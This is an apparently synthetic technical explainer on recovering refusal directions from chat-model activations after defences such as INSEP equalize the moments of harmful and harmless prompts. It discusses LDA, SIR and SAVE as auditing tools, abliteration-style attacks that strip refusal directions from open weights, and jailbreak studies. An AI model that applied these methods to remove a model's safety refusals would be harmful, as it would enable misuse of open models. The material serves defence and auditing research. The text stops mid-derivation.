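# Finding refusal subspaces after moment matching: what inverse regression, SAVE, kernel tests and nonlinear classifiers can recover

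## What it means to hide a refusal subspace by matching moments

A refusal subspace is a small set of directions in a chat model's activations along which the prompts it refuses differ from the prompts it answers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer (one of its successive processing steps) and one token position (a token is a word or a piece of one) while it processes a prompt. In an open model with seven or eight billion parameters, this vector typically has about 4,000 coordinates. Training a chat model to decline harmful requests leaves traces in its activations. Anyone who can download the weights can record the activations and compare those from harmful prompts (the harmful group) with those from harmless prompts (the harmless group).

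The usual comparison is between averages. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average activation from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

For each model, they found a layer and token position where this difference in means gave a refusal direction, meaning that changing activations along it changed whether the model refused.

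A defender can undermine this estimate by giving the two groups the same average. Then $r$ is zero apart from sampling noise, and its direction carries no information. Moment matching extends this to other summary statistics. How much protection it gives depends on which differences between the groups remain.

### Moments and three strengths of matching

A moment is an average of products of coordinates. For an activation with two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the first moments are the averages of $x_1$ and of $x_2$. The second moments are the averages of $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$, which together with the means give the two variances and the covariance. Third moments are averages of products such as $x_1^3$ or $x_1^2x_2$ and reflect lopsidedness in the distribution. Higher moments describe finer features of its shape.

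Suppose $x_1$ is −1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3 for harmful prompts, and 1 with probability 2/3 and −2 with probability 1/3 for harmless prompts. In both groups, $x_2$ is independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Statistic | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Means of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Variances of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Covariance | 0 | 0 |
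| Average of $x_1^3$ | 2 | −2 |

The two groups have exactly the same means and covariances. But $x_1$ still determines every prompt's group, because no value of $x_1$ occurs in both.

The weakest kind of matching makes the groups' averages equal along one chosen axis. If we shift the harmful group in the example by 5 units along $x_2$, the averages on $x_1$ still agree, but the mean vectors are far apart. The defence in *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) matches averages in this way along a single estimated axis.

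If two groups have equal mean vectors, their means match along every axis. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) restates a result from earlier work on erasing concepts: for the convex losses that people normally train with, such as logistic loss, the group means are equal if and only if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess. A linear classifier can still be more accurate than chance, because the result covers only convex losses. In the example above, logistic regression would learn nothing however much data it had, but a cutoff at $x_1 = 0$ sorts two thirds of each group correctly.

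Equal means and equal covariances together make the strongest of the three conditions. Singh and colleagues derive the smallest change of the form $Wx + b$ that brings one group into line with the other. With $\Sigma_H$ and $\Sigma_B$ for the harmful and harmless covariances, it is

$$W = \Sigma_H^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_H^{1/2}\,\Sigma_B\,\Sigma_H^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_H^{-1/2}, \qquad b = \mu_{\text{harmless}} - W\mu_{\text{harmful}}$$

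The map was designed for gender bias and toxic text, where it does more than matching the means alone. In the original representations of short web biographies, neighbouring biographies tended to share a gender. After the map was applied, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, which is what chance would give in that dataset. The map moves only one group, so something has to decide which group each input belongs to. For the biographies, the researchers trained a small neural network to do this, and it was right 96.8% of the time. A defender who ran such a map inside a chat model would first need a harmful-prompt detector, whose output would be a new difference between the groups. Training the model's weights until the moments agree avoids the explicit detector.

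If two distributions share all moments up to order $M$, then every polynomial of degree $M$ or less has the same average under both. *FGCARL* (2026), a paper on medical image segmentation, derives this and adds that a finite number of equal moments does not make the distributions equal. Once the means and covariances match, any linear or quadratic function of the activation has the same average in both groups, but the average of a cubic function may still differ.

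Matching higher moments requires both the defender and the auditor to compute many more values. *HoMM* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019), which matches third and fourth moments to adapt image classifiers to new data, puts the full array of third moments at about a million entries for 128 coordinates, and the fourth at about a hundred million. With 4,096 coordinates, there are over 11 billion distinct third moments.

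### The central subspace and four questions about it

Statisticians have a name for the thing that an auditor would want to recover. Take the activation $X$ and a label $Y$, here the prompt's group. A subspace $S$ is sufficient if the label depends on the activation only through its projection onto $S$:

$$Y \perp X \mid P_S X$$

This means that once the projection $P_SX$ is known, the rest of the activation adds no information about the label. The central subspace is the smallest subspace $S$ with this property. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the intersection of all such subspaces. In the two-coordinate example, it is the $x_1$ axis. If the label and the activation are independent, the central subspace contains only the zero vector, and complete hiding at a site would mean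 reaching this state. Equal means and covariances are not enough to guarantee it.

The intersection can fail to be sufficient, in which case no central subspace exists. If the bell-shaped noise in $x_2$ is replaced by a coin flip between −1 and 1, $x_1$ still determines every label. But so does $x_1 + 0.1x_2$, because each of its eight possible values corresponds to a single value of $x_1$. The two axes meet only at zero, which gives no information about the label. *Test function* (2011) recalls the standard result that such cases cannot occur when the activations have a density whose support is convex (a region without holes or dents), and proves that weaker conditions suffice. When a central subspace exists, it is unique, as *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (2025) notes.

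With the target defined, four separate questions arise about recovering it.

One question is whether the subspace is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data from the two distributions would determine it. In the example, it is. If the groups have identical distributions, no method can recover the subspace from them.

Testing the $x_1$ axis takes very little data if you already suspect it. With 36 prompts per group, the gap of 4 in the average of $x_1^3$ is four standard errors wide. Searching 4,000 dimensions for the axis is much harder, because many directions show differences by chance. Brugere and colleagues point out that when the dimension exceeds the batch size, some direction perfectly separates any finite batch. This would be true even of two batches from the same distribution, so a direction that perfectly splits the prompts used to find it is evidence of a real difference only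 if it also separates new prompts.

Even when a dataset contains enough information to identify the subspace, every known method of extracting it may take too much time or memory.

A subspace is readable if an observer can use it to tell the groups apart, and controlling if altering it changes whether the model refuses. The central subspace is defined by how a label and an activation vary together, so it need not be controlling. Only an intervention on the model can show how the model uses that information.

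### Why some difference has to remain

Hiding cannot be complete if the model still refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one, and its decision depends only on the activation at one site (one layer and one token position). If harmful and harmless prompts had the same distribution of activations at that site, the model would refuse both equally often, so the distributions must differ.

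*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the general form of this in work on algorithmic fairness. If a predictor gives a positive answer at the same rate in two groups, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' true rates of positive cases. That difference is 1 for a model that should refuse all harmful prompts and answer all harmless ones, so the share of harmful prompts it answers plus the share of harmless prompts it refuses is then at least 1. For example, the sum is 0 + 1 if the model refuses everything and 1/2 + 1/2 if it decides by flipping a fair coin.

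Real models make some mistakes, and the argument survives them. The tool is the data processing inequality, which Zhao and Gordon use in a general form: no processing step can make two distributions easier to tell apart. Measure the difference between the groups by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to any one event. Then

$$\left|P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless})\right| \le TV(P_{\text{harmful}}, P_{\text{harmless}})$$

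If a model refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, the distance between the two groups at the deciding site is at least 0.9. Some rule that reads only that site can therefore classify an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts with at least 95% accuracy. The inequality doesn't determine the rule's form, how many directions it uses or how hard it would be to find. It can hold even when the groups have equal means and covariances, as they do in the table above, where the distance is 1, the maximum.

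The weak point is the assumption about a single site. In a transformer chat model, attention updates the activation at each position using the activations at that position and all earlier ones, as the equations in Arditi and colleagues show. A defender could match the two groups perfectly at the last token of the prompt in layer 12, and attention in layer 13 could still carry over the difference from a token in the middle of the prompt. An audit of only the matched site would then find no difference, even though the model would still refuse.

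Two versions of the argument avoid this. The first treats the activations at every prompt position in a layer as a single long vector. The model computes the first token of its reply only from that vector, so if the choice of first token settles the refusal, the long vectors must differ between groups. The drawback is that the vector's dimension is 4,000 times the number of tokens. The second version uses the last layer's output at the final prompt token, from which the model directly computes the probabilities for the first token of the reply. If refusals and answers tend to start with different tokens, the groups must differ in that output. Neither version covers a reply that starts like an answer and becomes a refusal later.

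An auditor who checks only the prompt can miss signs of harmfulness that appear in the reply. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied successful jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusal training, on Llama-3.1-8B. When the jailbreak disguised the request as code, the prompt's activations at layer 27 were close to those of benign prompts, but they moved away from the benign cluster over the first 32 tokens of the reply. With another attack, which rewords the request, the signal of harmfulness was missing at the prompt and came back strongly in the reply. These jailbreaks all succeeded, so the recovered signal did not produce a refusal. The result shows only that activations that match at one position can still differ at others.

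### When equal means and covariances are enough

If the harmful and harmless groups are both Gaussian at a site, matching their means and covariances makes their distributions identical, because a Gaussian has no other parameters. No classifier or test can then separate the groups at that site. If only the harmless group is Gaussian, the harmful group can still differ from it in every moment from the third upward.

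Therefore, if a model still refuses the right prompts and its decision passes only through the matched site, the activations at that site cannot be Gaussian in both groups.

Direct evidence on the shape of activations is mixed. *Expected Attention* (2025), a paper on saving memory during text generation, finds activations mostly single-peaked and close to Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. *RDQ* (Singh, 2026), a paper on compressing models, reports that 27 of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B failed a normality test, though it lists six layers that passed, which would leave 26. One failing layer had two peaks. The two papers' findings are partly compatible, because a distribution can be close enough to Gaussian for engineering purposes and still fail a significance test. But neither paper separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and pooling two Gaussian groups with different averages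 produces a mixture that is not Gaussian. Low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data also tend to look nearly normal, as Ghojogh and colleagues note, so a few normal-looking histograms are weak evidence that the full distribution is Gaussian. A defender therefore has no good reason to assume that it is.

### Which label the method receives

"Harmful" and "refused" are different labels, although they have coincided so far, and a statistical method finds the subspace for whichever one it is given. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined cases where the labels disagree, namely harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by harmfulness, whether or not the model went on to refuse. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the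 formatting tokens that follow the instruction, they clustered by whether the model refused, so accepted harmful instructions were grouped with accepted harmless ones.

If a defender matches the means of harmful and harmless prompts, the means of refused and accepted prompts can still differ. Suppose half the prompts are harmful, and a model refuses 90% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones. Along some axis, let the mean activation be 1 for refused harmful prompts, −9 for accepted harmful prompts, 9 for refused harmless prompts and −1 for accepted harmless prompts. Harmful and harmless prompts then both average zero, but refused prompts average 1.8 and accepted prompts average −1.8.

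If a model refuses exactly the harmful prompts in a dataset, the refusal and harmfulness labels are identical there, and no analysis of that dataset can distinguish their subspaces. An auditor needs prompts where the labels differ. With enough of these, a four-way label (harmful or harmless, refused or accepted) is the safer choice. Its central subspace contains those for harmfulness and refusal, because merging categories can shrink a central subspace but never enlarge it. Ghojogh and colleagues state this property for labels cut into slices.

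## A defence that closes the gap between the averages: INSEP

INSEP is a defence for models whose weights anyone can download. It retrains a model until harmful and harmless prompts have almost the same average activation, while preserving the model's refusals. Brugere and colleagues, at J.P. Morgan, sort their training prompts by harmfulness, regardless of whether the model refuses them. A model that still refuses the right prompts must keep some difference between the two groups, and the researchers measured several differences that remained after training.

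### The ratio that training lowers

Each training step uses a small sample of harmful prompts, $U$, and a small sample of harmless prompts, $S$. At each layer, the method takes the activation $h$ at the last token of each prompt, computes the difference between the two samples' mean activations, and scales it to length 1 to get the vector $\hat r$.

Projecting an activation onto this vector gives a single number, $p = h \cdot \hat r$. The layer's separability is the squared gap between the two groups' averages of $p$, divided by the sum of their variances:

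$$d = \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}_U[p] - \mathbb{E}_S[p]\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_U[p] + \mathrm{Var}_S[p]}$$

If the averages are 2 apart and each group has a variance of 0.25, $d$ is 4/0.5 = 8. Halving all the activations would leave $d$ at 8, because the numerator and denominator would both fall by a factor of four.

INSEP works on one axis at a time, but that axis, $\hat r$, points along the difference between the two mean vectors, so the gap along it is the full distance between them. Reducing the gap to zero would make the mean vectors equal. Training can also lower the ratio by spreading the activations out along $\hat r$ without moving the averages. The ratio depends only on the sum of the variances, so variances of 1 and 3 give the same ratio as 2 and 2, and lowering the ratio doesn't push the two groups towards equal variances.

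The method recomputes $\hat r$ at every step, as an attacker would after each change to the model. By default, it then works on the layer with the largest current ratio.

### One training step

INSEP concentrates on the prompts that are easiest to tell apart. It draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts at random and keeps 64 of each. To choose them, it first whitens the activations, rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. It then finds the axis along which the harmful prompts lie farthest from the harmless average, and picks the 64 prompts from each group that together are most separable on that axis.

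There are about $10^{37}$ ways to choose 64 prompts from 128, far too many to try. But Brugere and colleagues argue that once the prompts are sorted by their position on the axis, the best 64 are always consecutive. Swapping in a distant prompt moves the group's average in proportion to the distance, but raises the variance in proportion to its square. Each group has 65 runs of 64 consecutive prompts, so there are only 65 × 65 = 4,225 pairs to compare.

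Whitening affects only this choice of prompts. The training step then reduces the ratio defined above, which is measured along the plain difference in means.

The step changes the model through a low-rank adapter, which leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to it. Training adjusts only these two matrices. INSEP's adapter has rank 32, so a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix needs 131,072 adjustable numbers, compared with about 4.2 million for full retraining. INSEP applies the adapter to the matrices through which each layer's attention and feed-forward parts add their results to the activation. Training runs for 150 steps by default.

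Lowering the ratio alone could destroy the refusals along with the gap, so the training objective has three more terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_d \frac{d}{d_0} + \lambda_r \mathcal{R} + \lambda_c \mathcal{C} + \lambda_p \mathcal{P}$$

Here $d_0$ is the separability before training. The researchers first collect the original model's replies and keep only its refusals of harmful prompts and its answers to harmless ones. $\mathcal{R}$ is large when the retrained model gives those refusals a low probability, and $\mathcal{C}$ is large when it gives those answers a low probability. $\mathcal{P}$ trains the model to refuse even when its reply already begins with an agreeing phrase such as "Sure, here is". The default weights are 4 for the separability term and $\mathcal{R}$, and 2 for $\mathcal{C}$ and $\mathcal{P}$.

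Brugere and colleagues retrained INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B with one part changed at a time to find out which parts matter. They scored each version from 0 to 1 by multiplying its safety under attack, the quality of its replies and the share of general knowledge it retained. The full method scored 0.878. Choosing prompts and layers at random lowered the score to 0.856, a difference small enough to be noise. Removing the separability term lowered it to 0.705, and removing the term for harmless answers lowered it to 0.486. In that last version, the model produced little harmful text, but it also refused many harmless requests and often wrote incoherently.

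### How well it resists attack

The main evaluation covers seven defences (INSEP and six earlier ones), five attacks and eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four attacks edit the weights to remove estimated refusal directions, and the fifth forces the reply to begin with an agreeing phrase. Replies from INSEP models had an average harm score of 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.499 for undefended models. INSEP's composite score averaged 0.799, compared with 0.563 for the next best defence. When only the most damaging attack on each model counted, INSEP averaged 0.741 and the runner-up 0.403. INSEP did worst on Mistral-7B, where harm scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.37.

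INSEP's protection has limits. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the defended Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.717, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.727. INSEP trains only on the last token of the prompt. When attackers could read any of the last five positions, worst-case harm on the same model was 0.328, compared with 0.133 for a version trained on all five. The attackers' prompts came largely from the same collections as INSEP's training prompts. Brugere and colleagues did not test attackers who optimize a new direction on the defended model, or a published attack that uses covariances as well as means.

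### What remains separable

To measure the remaining differences, the researchers estimated directions from 864 prompts per group at layer 8 of Llama-3.2-1B and tested them on other prompts. They scored each direction by its AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher along it than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Training reduced the squared distance between the mean vectors from 5.06 to 0.05. It also reduced the AUC along the difference in means, the usual estimate of the direction, from 0.997 to 0.488, which is about the same as guessing.

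Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) gave the opposite result. LDA treats the groups as sharing one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and scores activations along the direction

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little. This is equivalent to whitening the activations and then taking the difference in means. Along this direction, the AUC was 1.000 before training and 0.999 after.

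Brugere and colleagues repeated the comparison on three separately trained INSEP models and added other classifiers. A radial basis function (RBF) classifier classifies a new activation by its distance from known examples of each group, so its boundaries can be curved.

| Score used to separate the groups | AUC, undefended | AUC, three INSEP models |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1.000 | .533 to .594 |
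| LDA | 1.000 | .997 to 1.000 |
| RBF classifier, raw activations | 1.000 | .949 to .965 |
| RBF classifier, whitened activations | 1.000 | .997 to 1.000 |
| Length of the activation vector | .506 | .508 to .541 |

These AUCs come from prompts not used for fitting, which matters because the activations have more coordinates (2,048) than there were fitting prompts (1,728).

The classifiers could have reached high AUCs by recognizing the subject of each prompt rather than anything to do with refusal. The prompts came from INSEP's own training collections, where the harmless ones are general instructions on subjects far from those of the harmful ones. The LDA direction separates the two kinds of prompt, but removing it from INSEP models left the harm score near 0.04, so there is no sign that it controls refusal.

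Even the difference in means keeps some information. The researchers estimated it repeatedly from separate sets of 300 prompts and compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones in a space this large. The average cosine was 0.99 on the undefended model and about 0.8 on INSEP models, which is high enough that a real difference between the averages probably remains. When the researchers estimated the direction from harmful questions that INSEP had not trained on, its AUC was 0.65.

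### How a gap of 0.22 can separate two groups

A squared distance of 0.05 means that the two mean vectors are about 0.22 apart. Whether that gap is small depends on how much each group varies along the direction between the means. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.05 in that direction, the means are 4.4 standard deviations apart, which is enough to sort almost every prompt into the correct group.

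The gap must also have a component in a direction where the activations vary a lot. If the whole gap lay in a direction where they vary little, the difference in means would point there too and would separate the groups as well as LDA, which doesn't match the measurements.

Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, both Gaussian, with these values:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
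| Gap between the group averages | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation in each group | 3 | 0.05 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 0.03 | 4 |

The squared distance between the averages is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, the same as in the INSEP model. The difference in means points along (0.1, 0.2), so it mixes the precise coordinate $x_2$ with the noisy coordinate $x_1$. The standard deviation along that direction is

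$$\sqrt{0.2 \times 3^2 + 0.8 \times 0.05^2} \approx 1.34$$

where 0.2 and 0.8 are the squared weights of the two coordinates. A gap of 0.22 is only 0.17 of this standard deviation, which gives an AUC of about 0.55. LDA divides each coordinate's gap by its variance, giving weights of 0.1/9 ≈ 0.01 and 0.2/0.0025 = 80. It therefore all but ignores $x_1$ and reaches an AUC of about .998.

The Mahalanobis distance measures the gap after this correction for spread. With $\delta$ for the difference between the mean vectors, it is

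$$\Delta = \sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

In the example, it is 4.0, although the ordinary distance is 0.22. As long as $\Sigma$ can be inverted, it is zero only when the two mean vectors are equal.

INSEP's objective does little to reduce this distance. The ratio along the difference in means is low when the gap is small and that direction is noisy, even if part of the gap lies in a direction with very little noise. INSEP uses whitening to help select the prompts, but no term in its objective penalizes the separation that remains along the whitened direction.

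Brugere and colleagues also trained four INSEP models for 900 steps, six times the standard number, to see whether the remaining separation would disappear. This table shows the gap and spread along the difference in means, and figures for trained models are averages over the four runs.

| Training steps | Gap | Spread (standard deviation) | AUC, difference in means | Mahalanobis distance | AUC, LDA |
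|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.13 | 0.39 | .999 | 18.63 | 1.000 |
| 150 | 0.09 | 1.33 | .584 | 4.67 | .998 |
| 450 | 0.36 | 1.94 | .530 | 2.90 | .974 |
| 900 | 0.06 | 0.81 | .520 | 2.68 | .996 |

By step 150, training had cut the gap between the averages from 2.13 to 0.09 and widened the spread. The smaller gap accounts for most of the drop in separation, measured in standard deviations. It alone would have reduced the separation to 0.23 standard deviations, while the wider spread alone would have left it at 1.6.

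The Mahalanobis distance fell much more slowly, and its last values are hard to interpret. Sampling error alone would produce a distance of about 2.2 between two samples of 864 activations from the same distribution, if the covariance were known exactly. But estimating $\Sigma$ from fewer prompts than coordinates requires a correction that gives less weight to the directions with the least spread, which can make the distance too small. Two Gaussian groups that share a covariance and lie 2.68 apart would have an AUC of about .97, less than the .996 that LDA achieved. The AUC on new prompts, which barely changed, is the more reliable result.

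### Which moments INSEP matches

INSEP brings the two groups' means close together in raw units. LDA still separates the groups, and it uses only the difference in means and a shared covariance, so the means must still differ. A gap that is small relative to the overall size of the activations can be large relative to the noise in a particular direction.

The objective does not match second moments. It includes the variances only as a sum along one axis and omits the covariances between different directions. Third and higher moments can also differ. The RBF results could come from the leftover gap in the means, unequal spreads, or clusters of prompts on particular subjects.

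An optional version of INSEP stops targeting a layer once its separability is no greater than shuffled labels would produce. On Qwen2.5-7B, many layers reached that baseline during training. An auditor who ran the same check would learn only that the difference in means no longer separated the groups. The auditor would have to repeat the check for LDA and for differences in covariance.

Brugere and colleagues suggest reducing separation jointly along several "higher-order axes", which they say is untested. These axes are further directions from the whitened analysis, so the proposal still concerns means, not higher moments. Removing the separation in every direction would reduce the Mahalanobis distance to zero, and LDA would fail. LEACE, a method for erasing concepts from representations, already does this with a direct calculation, but Brugere and colleagues argue that applying it to refusal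 would delete the refusal behaviour. The two covariances could still differ even if the means were equal.

### The missing test: equal covariances

No published defence appears to equalize the full covariances of harmful and harmless activations. The defences most similar to INSEP interfere with the estimated refusal direction in other ways, and some make the two groups' moments less alike.

In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) add a false signal, or decoy. They alter some of a model's neurons to measure an activation's position $a$ along the refusal direction and write a large signal into other directions. The signal grows roughly as $a^2$ when $a$ is large and positive and stays small when $a$ is negative, so it appears mainly on harmful prompts. This enlarges the difference in means and turns it towards the decoy. Because the signal's strength depends on $a$,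 it should also add variance to the harmful group that the harmless group lacks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the decoy cut the standard attack's success rate from 85% to 1.8%, but an attacker who kept re-estimating the direction reached 65%.

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the refusal signal with a vector that the defender draws at random once and then keeps fixed, and adjusts later parts of the model to compensate. With Truong's setting for Llama-3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, the vector's length is about 1.6, compared with 1 for the direction it replaces. That part of the mean difference changes direction but doesn't shrink.

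The same is true of any fixed linear edit. If every activation $x$ becomes $Mx$, the mean difference $\delta$ becomes $M\delta$, which is zero only if $M$ deletes that direction. Muhamed and colleagues tried such edits, including a rotation, and found that an attacker could estimate the new difference in means from the edited model. A defender who wants equal moments has to treat the groups differently or change how the model computes its activations, as INSEP does.

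*Bait-and-Recover* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) distorts the activations at the layer where an attacker is expected to look and restores them at the next layer. With this defence, the lowest refusal rate an automated attack could reach rose from 16% to 72%, averaged over four open models. Like a defence that matches moments at one site, the defence leaves the original signal available elsewhere in the model.

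One older defence, *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), does aim at a whole distribution. It trains a model so that its activations on harmful text resemble Gaussian noise, using a kernel-based distance that can respond to differences in every moment. But the target is noise with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, not the distribution of harmless activations. If the training succeeded completely, harmful activations would have that mean and covariance, and there is no reason to expect harmless activations to have the same ones. The method is meant to prevent harmful fine-tuning, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it protects only against kinds of harm similar to those in its training data.

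The full premise therefore remains untested on any deployed defence. It requires a chat model that still refuses harmful requests even though the two groups have equal means and equal covariances. INSEP tests a weaker condition, in which the averages are close but LDA can still find the difference between them.

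## Equal averages, unequal spread: where sliced inverse regression fails and SAVE works

If a defender makes the two groups' averages equal in every direction, including the low-noise directions that INSEP leaves alone, LDA can no longer separate the groups. They can still differ in how widely their activations spread.

Suppose we pool activations from equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and whiten them together. Both groups are Gaussian with mean 0. Along one hidden direction, $x_1$, the harmful group has variance 1.75 and the harmless group has variance 0.25. In every other direction, both groups have variance 1.

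The central subspace is the $x_1$ axis, but the pooled variance doesn't distinguish it from any other direction, because 1.75 and 0.25 average to 1, the variance that whitening gives every direction. Every linear score has an AUC of exactly 0.5. But harmful prompts tend to lie farther from zero along $x_1$, on either side, so the score $x_1^2$ has an AUC of 0.77, and a rule that flags every prompt with $|x_1| > 0.75$ classifies about 72% of prompts correctly.

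A model could not refuse 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones using this direction alone, because those rates require a total variation distance of at least 0.9 between the groups, and the distance here is about 0.44. To reach those rates through unequal spread, a defended model would need several such directions, or a more extreme difference in variance along one.

### SIR and SAVE step by step

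Predicting a label from thousands of coordinates is hard. Sliced inverse regression (SIR) turns the problem round and asks how the activation varies with the label, which for two groups takes only two values. Li (1991), in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, set the method out for a numerical response, which he cut into intervals called slices. When the labels are already classes, the classes serve as the slices, as Ghojogh and colleagues explain. The procedure is then:

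1. Whiten every activation: $z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$, where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the pooled mean and covariance.
2. Sort the whitened activations by label and compute each group's average, $m_y$.
3. Form the matrix below, where $p_y$ is the share of prompts in group $y$, and find its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
4. Multiply those eigenvectors by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ to return to the original coordinates.

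$$M_{\text{SIR}} = \sum_y p_y\, m_y m_y^{\top}$$

For any unit vector $u$, $u^{\top}M_{\text{SIR}}\,u$ is the variance of the group averages along $u$. In the example both averages are zero, so $M_{\text{SIR}}$ is zero and SIR finds no direction.

Li knew of this weakness. He pointed out that SIR fails when the response depends symmetrically on a direction and the data are symmetric there too, and suggested looking at the covariance within each slice. In whitened data, he noted, an eigenvalue other than 1 in a slice's covariance marks a relevant direction, at least when the data are normal. Cook and Weisberg independently turned the same idea into sliced average variance estimation (SAVE) in 1991. SAVE whitens the data in the same way, but then computes each group's covariance $V_y$ and forms

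$$M_{\text{SAVE}} = \sum_y p_y\,(I - V_y)^2$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which is the pooled covariance after whitening. The square matters. Along $x_1$, the entries of $I - V_y$ are −0.75 for harmful prompts and 0.75 for harmless ones, and a plain average would cancel them. With the square, the value is

$$\tfrac12(-0.75)^2 + \tfrac12(0.75)^2 = 0.5625$$

In every other direction it is zero. The only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is therefore $x_1$, and SAVE recovers the central subspace exactly.

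That result assumes unlimited data. *Asymptotics for Sliced Average Variance Estimation* (Li and Zhu, 2007) shows that SAVE's accuracy on a finite sample depends on the kind of response. If the response is continuous and each slice holds a fixed number of points, SAVE does not converge to the right answer however large the sample. If the response takes finitely many values, as a group label does, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the sample size. However, the analysis holds the number of coordinates fixed while the sample grows, which is far from the situation of an auditor with 2,048 coordinates and a few hundred prompts.

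### Two conditions, and what goes wrong without them

Both methods can return directions that do not belong to the central subspace. Two conditions on the pooled data rule this out. Write $P$ for the projection onto the central subspace of the whitened data. The linearity condition is

$$E[z \mid Pz] = Pz$$

It requires that once an activation's position in the subspace is known, the expected position in every other direction is zero. The constant-variance condition is

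$$\mathrm{Cov}(z \mid Pz) = I - P$$

It requires the spread in those other directions to also be the same everywhere in the subspace. SIR needs only the linearity condition, and SAVE needs both.

The reason is short. The label affects the activation only through $Pz$, so the average of $z$ in a group is the group's average of $E[z \mid Pz]$. Under linearity, this equals $P m_y$, which lies inside the subspace. Adding the constant-variance condition gives $V_y = (I - P) + P V_y P$, and so

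$$I - V_y = P\,(I - V_y)\,P$$

Everything that SAVE adds up then lies inside the subspace too.

SIR fails if we leave the variances along $x_1$ unchanged and add a second coordinate, $x_2$, equal to $x_1^2 - 1$ plus independent noise. The label still depends only on $x_1$, which averages zero in both groups, but $x_2$ averages 0.75 in the harmful group and −0.75 in the harmless group. SIR therefore returns the $x_2$ axis and misses the $x_1$ axis, which is the entire central subspace.

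SAVE can return too large a subspace even when linearity holds. Let $x_2 = x_1 e$, where $e$ is independent standard Gaussian noise. Then $x_2$ has mean zero for every value of $x_1$, but its spread grows with $|x_1|$. Its variance is 1.75 in the harmful group and 0.25 in the harmless group, the same as for $x_1$. SAVE therefore gives both axes the value 0.5625 and returns a plane, although the central subspace is a line.

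These failures are less serious for an audit than they look. In both examples the extra direction separates the groups, so the finding that the groups differ holds without any condition. But the auditor can no longer claim to have found the smallest subspace, or be sure that nothing outside the reported directions matters, since SIR missed the important direction in the curved example.

It is uncertain whether activations satisfy the conditions. Li and Wang (2007) argue in *On Directional Regression for Dimension Reduction* that both hold approximately in high dimensions, because low-dimensional projections of such data tend to look normal. But their argument is about random directions, and the refusal directions a model learns in training are not random. Li advised inspecting the data for outliers and clusters, and removing or separating them before the analysis. Prompts on different subjects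 are an obvious source of clusters.

### What two groups allow

With only two groups, simple algebra shows exactly what each method can find. *Dimension Reduction in Binary Response Regression* (Cook and Lee, 1999) compares three existing methods in this setting, SIR, SAVE and principal Hessian directions, and adds a new one, the difference of covariances.

Let $\delta = m_1 - m_0$ be the difference between the groups' whitened averages. The pooled average is zero, which forces $m_1 = p_0\delta$ and $m_0 = -p_1\delta$. Substituting these into SIR's matrix gives

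$$M_{\text{SIR}} = p_0p_1\,\delta\delta^{\top}$$

This matrix has at most one nonzero eigenvalue, so SIR can return at most one direction, however many the central subspace contains, and none when the averages are equal. In the original coordinates this direction is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, the same direction LDA finds for two groups. LDA uses the covariance within groups instead of the covariance of the pooled data, but this changes only the vector's length. SIR would therefore also find the separation that INSEP leaves behind.

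For SAVE, let $D = V_1 - V_0$ be the difference between the group covariances. The pooled covariance is the identity, and it is made up of the average covariance within groups plus $p_0p_1\delta\delta^{\top}$. Solving for each group gives

$$I - V_1 = p_0p_1\,\delta\delta^{\top} - p_0D, \qquad I - V_0 = p_0p_1\,\delta\delta^{\top} + p_1D$$

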